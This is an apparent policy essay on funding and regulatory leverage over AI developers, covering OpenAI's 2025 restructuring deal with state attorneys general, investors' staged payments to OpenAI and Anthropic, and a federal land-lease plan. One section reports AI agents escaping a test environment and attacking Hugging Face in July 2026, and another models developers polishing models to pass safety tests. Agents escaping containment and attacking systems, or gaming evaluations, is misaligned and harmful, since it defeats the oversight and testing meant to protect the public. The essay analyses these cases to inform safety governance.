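Regulation can serve the same purpose as an assurance contract without anyone signing one, provided it covers the right companies. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the regulator first announces minimum safety levels for the company that builds a general-purpose model, the company that adapts it, or both. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue, after which the builder invests in safety and the adapter adds to that investment.

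A numerical example illustrates the paper's formulas for the case where safety is the only quality that matters. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns 2, which the two companies share equally, and each company's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company earns 1.5 after costs.

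Suppose the law now requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of 1.6, which it already exceeds. The builder can then stop investing in safety altogether, because the adapter has to supply the full 1.6 by itself. The builder's profit rises slightly to 1.6, the adapter's falls to 0.32, and the product is less safe than it was without the law.

A stricter law that covers both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, as mentioned in the previous section. If the law requires a safety level of 1.2 from the builder and 2.6 in the finished product, the builder earns 1.88 and the adapter 1.62, assuming the revenue split stays fixed. In the paper's example with one builder and three adapters, a safety minimum for the adapters alone reduced safety in two of the three products.

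Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler cost formula and lack of direct competition between adapters. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards for either the supplier or its customers never reduce total investment in safety, but very strict standards reduce profits and may drive the supplier out of the market.

Subsidies for safety work raise both safety and profits in the same model, but they cost public money. A subsidy to the customers raises total safety work if they already do some safety training of their own, but if they rely entirely on the supplier, the subsidy has to go to the supplier. Halving the customers' cost of safety training raises the level of safety investment they aim for by about 41 per cent if the risk of accidents falls in inverse proportion to the amount of training data, and by more if additional data helps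 less. A subsidy to the supplier could also correct its tendency to invest too little, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

Both models assume that companies obey the rules, so neither covers a developer that signs a commitment and later breaks it. Tsoy's also assumes that the AI model does not allow one customer to drive the others out of business. Neither paper compares payment before and after a signature, but Tsoy's formulas imply that a fixed advance would work differently from the subsidy. The subsidy lowers the price of each additional piece of safety training, so a company receives more money only by doing more training. A fixed advance would add the same amount to the supplier's profit whatever it spent on safety, so it would not change the most profitable level of spending unless the supplier were otherwise about to leave the market.

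## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring: approval held back until safety terms were signed

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose a new corporate form for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In return, they required the company to accept terms on safety and governance before they made that promise.

### Why OpenAI needed the two states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A for-profit subsidiary later raised money from investors, under the nonprofit's control and with a cap on investors' returns. By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The newsletter Obsolete pointed out that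 the change would remove the profit caps, and *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* adds that it freed the company to sell shares to the public.

A charity has no shareholders to approve such a change, as an ordinary company does. The people it exists to help usually cannot sue to protect its assets, so the state does this for them. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even when the nonprofit is incorporated elsewhere. Either attorney general could have gone to court to delay or stop the restructuring.

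A long delay in restructuring could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars. In April 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, announced that it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due that month and $30 billion in December. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, the second payment would shrink to $10 billion. Other investors had also made funding conditional on the restructuring.

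### From the first review to the signature

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's plans to restructure. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under the original plan, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business. OpenAI could not safely restructure while the two reviews were open, and from April 2025 SoftBank was holding back $20 billion until it did so.

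In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control and instead proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, but OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and a public campaign against the conversion. The company did not concede that the law required the change. In a letter to Bonta that month answering a petition against its plans, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

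Jennings and Bonta spent the summer examining the new plan. On 4 September they wrote to OpenAI's board about a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, both of which news reports or a lawsuit had linked to conversations with ChatGPT. They said that OpenAI and its industry "are not where they need to be" on safety, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). They also reminded the board that the restructuring "is subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*. OpenAI had announced parental controls two days before the letter, in the same week that its lawyers met Jennings's and Bonta's offices, so it is hard to tell how much the pending approval influenced the announcement.

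OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Microsoft, an early investor with its own contractual rights, had also reached an agreement with OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. SoftBank paid the last of its investment in December.

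### The power to stop a release

Jennings made her statement conditional on eight commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum whose 28 numbered paragraphs cover most of the same commitments in more detail. Under both sets of terms, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors, and the company adopts the nonprofit's mission unchanged.

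Both also protect the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors who review how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and may not join the company's. He can still attend all the company's board meetings, and he receives the same papers as its directors. The memorandum requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety.

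A court could enforce these terms if OpenAI abolished the committee or released a model that the committee had blocked. It would have much weaker grounds to act if the committee approved a dangerous model, because OpenAI promised only that the committee would have the power to stop a release. The memorandum doesn't specify when the committee must use that power.

The nonprofit's board had already given the committee these powers in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". The states got OpenAI to promise to keep an arrangement that it could previously have changed by itself. This protects the public if OpenAI changes its mind, but it required little change from the company at the time.

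### The duty to put the mission first

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' profits against the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule for safety and security, under which its directors must "consider only the Mission" and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it binds directors under Delaware company law as well as through the agreement with California.

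The mission is hard for a court to apply because it is so broad. A director who wants to release a model quickly can say that people will benefit from having it. OpenAI has argued that releasing AI widely is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and with proper information. A state would probably need evidence, such as minutes or messages, that directors had overridden a safety concern to earn more money.

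### Notice to the attorneys general

The nonprofit must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, an amendment that weakens the nonprofit's special voting shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. This notice requirement is the easiest part of the memorandum to enforce, because a judge needs only to compare the date of the notice with the date of the agreement. Bonta's office can also hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

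Notice gives the state time to act but no veto. If Bonta disliked a proposed change, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to block it. The list does not expressly include amendments to the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. OpenAI must give "advance notice" of changes to the committee's authority, with no minimum number of days. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

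The other terms of the California memorandum vary widely in how easily a court could find a breach.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit-only directors | One more within a year, besides the committee's chair | The membership of the two boards |
| Independent directors | A majority on the company's board | Little, because that board decides who is independent |
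| Public reports | At least one a year on progress towards the mission | Whether a report appeared |
| Meetings with the attorney general's office | Quarterly with the company's senior staff, twice a year with a committee of the nonprofit's board | The dates, though both sides could dispute what counts as "timely information" |
| Risks to teenagers and others | To "continue to undertake measures" to reduce them | Very little, since almost any measure would do |
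| Headquarters | To stay in California, subject to the directors' legal duties | Whether OpenAI moved, though directors could say the mission required it |

### Remedies for breach

Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. It sets no fine or other fixed penalty. If OpenAI broke a term, Bonta would probably ask a judge to order compliance. Such an order works well when an appointment is overdue or a notice is missing, but badly when OpenAI has already released a model.

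Bonta's promise not to object depends on the information OpenAI gave him, and he reserved all his other rights. If the company had concealed something important, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him and challenge the restructuring. This is the closest the agreement comes to a clawback. But investors have since put in tens of billions of dollars, relying on the new structure, and a court would hesitate to undo the restructuring, so OpenAI probably sees little risk of that. The Delaware announcement mentions no penalties, although Jennings kept her general powers over Delaware nonprofits.

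### Applying the signing condition

OpenAI had received nothing from the states in advance, so it had to weigh the whole value of their approval, plus its future stake, against the burden of complying.

That value is hard to estimate. SoftBank's extra $20 billion was payment for shares, so losing it would have cost OpenAI less than $20 billion, because it could have sold those shares to somebody else on worse terms. Suppose, using invented figures, that the worse terms and delay would have cost OpenAI $2 billion, that complying with the states' conditions would cost $500 million, and that its future stake was $100 million. With approval held back, refusing would cost OpenAI $2.1 billion and signing would cost $500 million, so it would sign. If the states had approved the restructuring first and set their conditions afterwards, refusing would have cost only $100 million, so it would have refused.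 The real margin was probably wide too, because many of the conditions described what OpenAI was already doing.

The deadline applied to OpenAI but not to either state, so refusing the states' terms became harder for the company as the year went on. Its alternative was to restructure over their objections and defend itself in court. OpenAI had nine months to do that when SoftBank announced its terms, but only nine weeks by the end of October, too little time for a contested case about the powers of two attorneys general.

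However, California stood to lose economically if OpenAI left. The memorandum opens with a long passage on the company's jobs, growth and tax revenue in the state, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay as one of Bonta's achievements. He could not use any leverage that went toward keeping the headquarters to get stronger safety terms as well.

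The nonprofit's control of the company is the term most likely to have depended on signing before approval, because OpenAI's first plan would have ended that control. OpenAI might have agreed to keep its safety committee even if the states had asked after approval. But it would have had less reason to restore the nonprofit's control once the states had approved a structure without it and investors had bought shares on that basis.

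### Objections to the deal

Critics doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its control. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from a consumer advocacy group, had urged both officials to reject the plan. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" after the deal because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), experts and advocates also described several ways the company could end up in charge. The nonprofit's stake of about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion, adds to this concern. It makes the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world, but also means that the charity gains when the company's share price rises.

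Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, attacking what he called a "hastily arranged deal". The charge is weak, since Jennings had been reviewing OpenAI's plans for more than a year. Toberoff's client also owns a rival AI developer.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, gave a more favourable verdict. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and judged the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The coalition gave most weight to the duty to put the mission first on safety. The attorneys general could add that their alternative was to sue, and that if they had lost, OpenAI would have had no new obligations.

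The objection about leverage is harder to answer, because a state can withhold approval only once. After 28 October 2025, OpenAI needed nothing more from either office to restructure. In the invented example, this removes the $2 billion and leaves only the future stake of $100 million as an incentive to comply. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The coalition could appeal to his duty to protect charitable assets, but he had no further approval to withhold.

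### The first year of compliance

OpenAI met the one-year deadline for adding a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks early, when Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics of the deal published a year after it. The review criticizes OpenAI for doing the bare minimum. One would expect that of a company that had already received the whole concession, but it was also all the states had asked for.

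The same critics object that OpenAI has closed several safety teams, including Preparedness, which it closed shortly before a serious security incident in July 2026. None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs requires the nonprofit to staff and fund the safety committee properly, although the critics argue that the memorandum does. The closest paragraph requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. The nonprofit's directors could therefore get the committee a large staff by asking for one, but nine of the eleven also run the company that would have to pay for it.

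*OpenAI Report Card* also criticises OpenAI for removing the word "safety" from its mission statement. The memorandum protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere would not by itself break the agreement.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

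The states had negotiated mainly over the release of models, but this harm came from models being tested. The safety committee's remit includes development, so it could have demanded tighter controls on testing. But the memorandum sets no security standard for tests and does not require OpenAI to report incidents to the attorney general. OpenAI could easily have promised in 2025 to report every escape within a few days, and compliance would have been easy to check.

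Alabama, which had no agreement with OpenAI, was the first of the three states to announce a subpoena, on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He had said earlier that his office had been engaged with the incident from the start, according to Shopifreaks' summary of Politico's reporting (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Delaware had also served a subpoena by early November (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

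The regular meetings promised in the memorandum evidently did not give California the information it wanted. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the company's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

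### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued the nonprofit and the company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

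The complaint's first page gives two legal grounds, California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. Both apply to businesses that have no agreement with the state, so California could have brought these claims without the 2025 agreement. The agreement did not protect OpenAI from the claims, because it preserves each side's rights in any other litigation. OpenAI's promises may still matter in court, since Bonta also argues that the company's safety assurances deceived the public.

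California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, too little to affect a company of OpenAI's size, but a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is suing over.

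Most importantly, California is asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to have secure test environments and systems to monitor the agents inside them. The order would give OpenAI a specific, enforceable duty on testing, which the 2025 memorandum lacks. California would have to prove its case to get the order, whereas in October 2025 it could have made the same duty a condition of its approval. The court had not ruled on any of the allegations when the Associated Press reported on the suit on 17 November.

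## Investors' staged payments to OpenAI and Anthropic

An investor who pays in instalments can withhold money several times, whereas a state can withhold its approval of a restructuring only once. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young and risky companies, have paid in instalments for decades, and several of the largest backers of OpenAI and Anthropic now do the same. These backers could have made the later payments depend on safety work, but no publicly known condition does so.

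### Why venture investors pay in instalments

A founder usually knows better than the investors whether a product works, and often wants to carry on even when it doesn't. An investor who has paid for only one year can look at the results and stop paying, but could do little after paying for five years in advance.

Roth (2018) points out in *Flexibility Versus Agency* that a company can run its project more cheaply if it gets more of its money at the start instead of in later instalments. But the investor then has more to lose if the founder misuses the money, and can no longer wait for better information before paying. The best schedule depends on whether the savings outweigh these disadvantages.

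*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) tested this reasoning on a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries that had few tangible assets, spent heavily on research, or had high market values relative to the book value of their assets. Such companies are hard for outsiders to judge and leave little to sell if they fail. An AI developer that rents its computing power fits this description well.

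*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examines the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital firms between 1987 and 1999. Investors promised a median of $4.5 million per round and paid a median of $3.6 million at the closing. In nearly 15 per cent of all rounds, and about 20 per cent of first rounds, they held back part of the money until the company met a condition. In two cases they paid only 5 per cent at the start.

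The conditions were mostly events that an outsider could confirm. In about 9 per cent of all rounds, payment depended on an action, such as hiring a chief executive or starting to develop new facilities. In about 4 per cent it depended on financial results, and in 3 per cent on other results, such as an approved patent or a completed clinical test. Staging is more common than these figures suggest, because many investors provide a small sum and make the company negotiate a new round to get more.

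Investors who controlled the board and the shareholder vote were also more likely to hold back money. Investors had a majority of votes in 53 per cent of rounds even if the company met all its targets, and in 69 per cent if it missed them. *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2004), a later study of 67 investments by 11 firms, found that conflicts of interest and hold-up problems influenced the design of contracts, but the wish to share risk did not.

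The 14 firms in the 2003 study all had a relationship with the researchers, so they were not a random sample. The study describes the contracts that experienced investors chose to write, but it did not test whether companies with staged funding did better.

### Polishing the result

Companies can game the milestones that trigger payments. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) models an investor who can abandon a project after seeing its early results. The founder wants the project to continue, so they have a reason to make those results look better than they are, which economists call window dressing. For example, a software company might offer steep discounts to bring next year's sales into this year. The investor sees strong sales and pays, but the company has fewer customers left to sell to next year.

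*Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the founder always manipulates the results if the investor holds an ordinary mixture of debt and shares. It proposes a convertible loan instead, which the investor can exchange for shares. This discourages the founder from making the results look better than they are, because an investor who believes that the company is thriving will take shares, and with them part of the profits that the founder hoped to keep.

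*Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) finds that long-term funding can lead to either more or less total manipulation than two rounds of short-term funding. It also finds that measures against fraud work better in the first round.

Using a safety test as a milestone encourages the same behaviour. Suppose a funder will pay 100 if a model passes a test of whether it helps users build weapons. Removing the dangerous ability costs the developer 80. Training the model to refuse the questions the developer expects on the test costs 5 but leaves the ability in place. If both methods are certain to pass, the developer gains 20 by removing the ability and 95 by training for the test.

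Unexpected questions help if they catch the polished model often enough. Let p be the chance that it still passes. The real work pays better only if

100 − 80 > 100p − 5

which means that p must be below 0.25. The test has to catch the polished model more than three times in four. Doubling the payment to 200 relaxes the limit to 0.625, because the developer then loses more by failing. But if the test cannot distinguish the two models at all, no payment is large enough.

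A convertible loan would not solve this, because a high safety score gives an investor little reason to convert the loan into shares. Kaplan and Strömberg found that contracts in volatile, research-heavy industries relied less on explicit targets and more on founders earning their shares by staying, possibly because targets there are noisy and easy to game. The closest equivalent in a safety agreement is for the funder to pay the developer for giving outside testers sustained access, whatever they find, because a developer paid only for passing a test has a reason not to look for dangers that the test misses.

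### Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat

The smallest of the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic considered here was the only one whose stated purpose was safety. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit. The foundation planned to pay $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. It expected to gain more from this partnership than from the research the money would fund, because it wanted a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

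The foundation paid OpenAI in yearly instalments but published no milestone that OpenAI had to meet to receive them. Its influence came from its board seat. Unlike a milestone, a seat lets a funder respond to problems that nobody foresaw when the grant was written. But a director has only one vote and owes a legal duty to the organisation, not to the funder. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher and now Anthropic's chief executive. Such ties can help a funder learn what is going on, but may make it less willing to stop the payments.

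Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than thirty times the grant, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but OpenAI depended on its staff and on Microsoft far more than on any funder concerned with safety.

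### Chip makers' deals with OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The companies said Nvidia would invest in stages as OpenAI deployed each of ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to press reports citing unnamed sources, Nvidia would pay the first $10 billion once the companies had signed a firm purchase agreement.

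This trigger rewarded OpenAI for buying from Nvidia, its investor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated the company's sales at about $35 billion per gigawatt of data centre, so a $10 billion instalment would have come with orders worth more than three times as much.

A letter of intent usually lets either party withdraw, and this one never became a binding contract. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares as part of a larger funding round, and the announced terms did not tie the money to gigawatts. Huang said the following month that investing the full $100 billion was probably no longer an option because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

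Nvidia's rival AMD went further in holding back value. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI couldn't use any of the warrants at signing. According to AMD's securities filing, the first batch becomes available when OpenAI deploys its first gigawatt, planned for the second half of 2026, and later batches follow as purchases grow towards six. OpenAI also has to meet technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's share price has to reach a series of targets ending at $600. At that price the full package would be worth $96 billion.

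### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

Amazon committed up to $50 billion in the same February 2026 round as Nvidia. It agreed to pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion when OpenAI met "certain conditions", which the companies did not specify in their announcement. OpenAI also agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years.

The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the later payments might depend on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reported that OpenAI had postponed its listing to 2027, so the listing condition, if it exists, was still unmet in late 2026.

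The other reported condition would reward OpenAI for building the kind of system that most worries safety researchers. A developer close to building one would lose $35 billion by pausing, in addition to the usual costs of delay.

### Google's and Amazon's commitments to Anthropic

In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic. It provided $10 billion immediately and made the other $30 billion depend on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Public accounts of the deal do not define the milestones.

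Amazon made a similar commitment to Anthropic that month. It invested $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which cites CNBC. Anthropic's prospectus, as described in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, calls the $20 billion an option for Amazon to invest. Anthropic could earn milestone payments by meeting the targets, whereas an option would let Amazon decide whether to invest. The prospectus put Amazon's total investment since 2023 at $13 billion. That equals the $8 billion from before April plus the first $5 billion, so Amazon had apparently paid none of the $20 billion by then.

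The prospectus also discloses that Amazon will separately provide up to $15 billion of financing, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, and it owes that money even if it doesn't use the computers. If Anthropic paused training for safety reasons, it would lose revenue from later models and still owe Amazon the same amount. The contract therefore raises the cost of a commitment to pause, as early computing power did in the bargaining model.

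| Deal | Maximum | Paid at once | Condition for the rest | Who gave the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | $10 million in the first year | Passage of time | The foundation |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2025 letter | $100 billion | None | Each gigawatt deployed | Both companies |
| AMD and OpenAI, 2025 | 160 million shares | None | Chip purchases, AMD's share price, technical and commercial results | AMD's filing |
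| Amazon and OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | $15 billion | A listing or artificial general intelligence | Unnamed sources |
| Google and Anthropic, 2026 | $40 billion | $10 billion | Undefined milestones | Fortune |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2026 | $25 billion | $5 billion | Commercial milestones | CNBC, cited by Augment |
| Amazon's financing for Anthropic | $15 billion | None | Computing capacity | Anthropic's prospectus |

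The technology companies held back a much larger part of their money than most venture investors do, but they had less control. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and it has no seat on the board. Contracts limit Amazon's stake to 12 per cent and Google's to 15 per cent.

An investor also loses the leverage of an unpaid instalment if the company's value rises after the parties fix the share price. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and at about $1.1 trillion in November. Suppose an investor had promised in February to buy $30 billion of shares later at the February price. By November, Anthropic could have sold those shares to somebody else for about $87 billion, so it would have benefited if the investor had withheld the money. The share prices for Google's and Amazon's later payments are not public. A funder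 that wants to keep its leverage over a growing company should let the share price for each instalment follow the market.

### Why the triggers left out safety

The disclosed triggers for payment concern purchases, computing capacity, share prices and commercial results. A confidential contract might contain a safety condition, but neither the companies nor the unnamed sources have mentioned one. SoftBank's demand that OpenAI restructure came closest to a governance trigger, but the restructuring was meant to give investors more conventional rights, and the demand set no safety standard.

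Large investors have a financial reason to care about accidents. At the listing price, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were each worth more than $100 billion, so a scandal that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost each of them over $10 billion.

However, most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on the public. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure costs Anthropic $10 billion in lost sales and prevents $40 billion of expected harm, of which $5 billion would fall on Anthropic and the rest on the public. For society, the measure is well worth its cost, but Anthropic's shareholders lose $5 billion. An investor with 14 per cent of the shares, roughly Google's stake, would lose $700 million, so it has no financial reason to demand the measure.

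Amazon and Google also earn money when Anthropic trains and runs models on their computers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes them as Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales channels and direct rivals, and reports the company's warning that conflicts of interest could affect its access to computing power. If Google could withhold $30 billion because it judged a new Claude model unsafe, it could also use that power to delay a competitor. Anthropic would have good reason to refuse such a term, and competition authorities might object to it. An independent tester could make the decision instead, but the investor would then be paying for a safeguard it did not control.

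Anthropic could also choose its investors. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) reports that the company set out to raise $5 billion in the summer of 2025, ended up with $13 billion, and named 19 participants. An investor that insisted on burdensome safety terms would probably have lost its place to one that did not. A joint demand from several of the largest investors would have been harder to refuse.

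### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to six technology companies raised another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold more than 23 million of the shares. They received about $1.9 billion, which left roughly $105 billion for the company before fees.

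A public shareholder pays in full at the start and has no later instalment to withhold. Shareholders who become unhappy with Anthropic's safety record can sell, but the buyer's money goes to them, so Anthropic loses no money. A fall in the share price would still hurt the founders and employees, and would make it more expensive for the company to raise money again. But the price also falls when a safety measure delays a profitable product, so pressure from the share price does not reliably favour safety.

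Public shareholders cannot make up for this with votes. They hold 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, and the seven founders hold the other 50.1 per cent through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees that Anthropic set up to look after its public mission, elects four of the seven directors. The trust could use this majority to press for safety from inside the company, as Open Philanthropy hoped to do at OpenAI with one board seat. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi doubts that it will, arguing that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

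The listing also reduces the leverage of investors who still pay in stages. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the new money takes that to about $237 billion. If Google's $30 billion and Amazon's $20 billion were still unpaid, they would equal about a fifth of this sum. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also had the option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the listing. Each dollar it spent would reduce by a dollar the $20 billion of convertible notes that Anthropic could still issue under their agreement. Alphabet was one of the six buyers in the private sale, so some money that might have arrived in later instalments probably arrived at once.

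Anthropic will probably still have to borrow or sell more shares unless its revenue grows very quickly, because it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within a year. Lenders can set conditions more easily than public shareholders can, since a loan agreement can let them stop lending or demand early repayment if the borrower breaks a promise.

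Shareholders do gain one legal right that could bear on safety, which is to sue under American securities law if a prospectus contains a material falsehood. A company therefore takes a risk if it describes safety tests that it does not perform. The law does not oblige the company to continue the tests, as long as it is honest about stopping. Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). This warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company hid the danger. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but makes any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

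OpenAI may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. If the report about Amazon's conditions is right, the listing would release up to $35 billion from Amazon just as OpenAI gained access to public investors, who pay in full upfront.

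## The 2025 US plan to lease federal land to AI developers in return for safety duties

In January 2025 the US government offered to lease federal land to AI developers for data centres and asked for safety duties in return. No large technology investor is known to have asked for such duties. The government planned to hand over the land only after a developer had signed a lease containing the duties, which is the recommended order under the bargaining model. A new president withdrew the offer before any developer had signed.

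### What the government offered

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The order directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that would suit a "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could train a model roughly as good as the best of its time.

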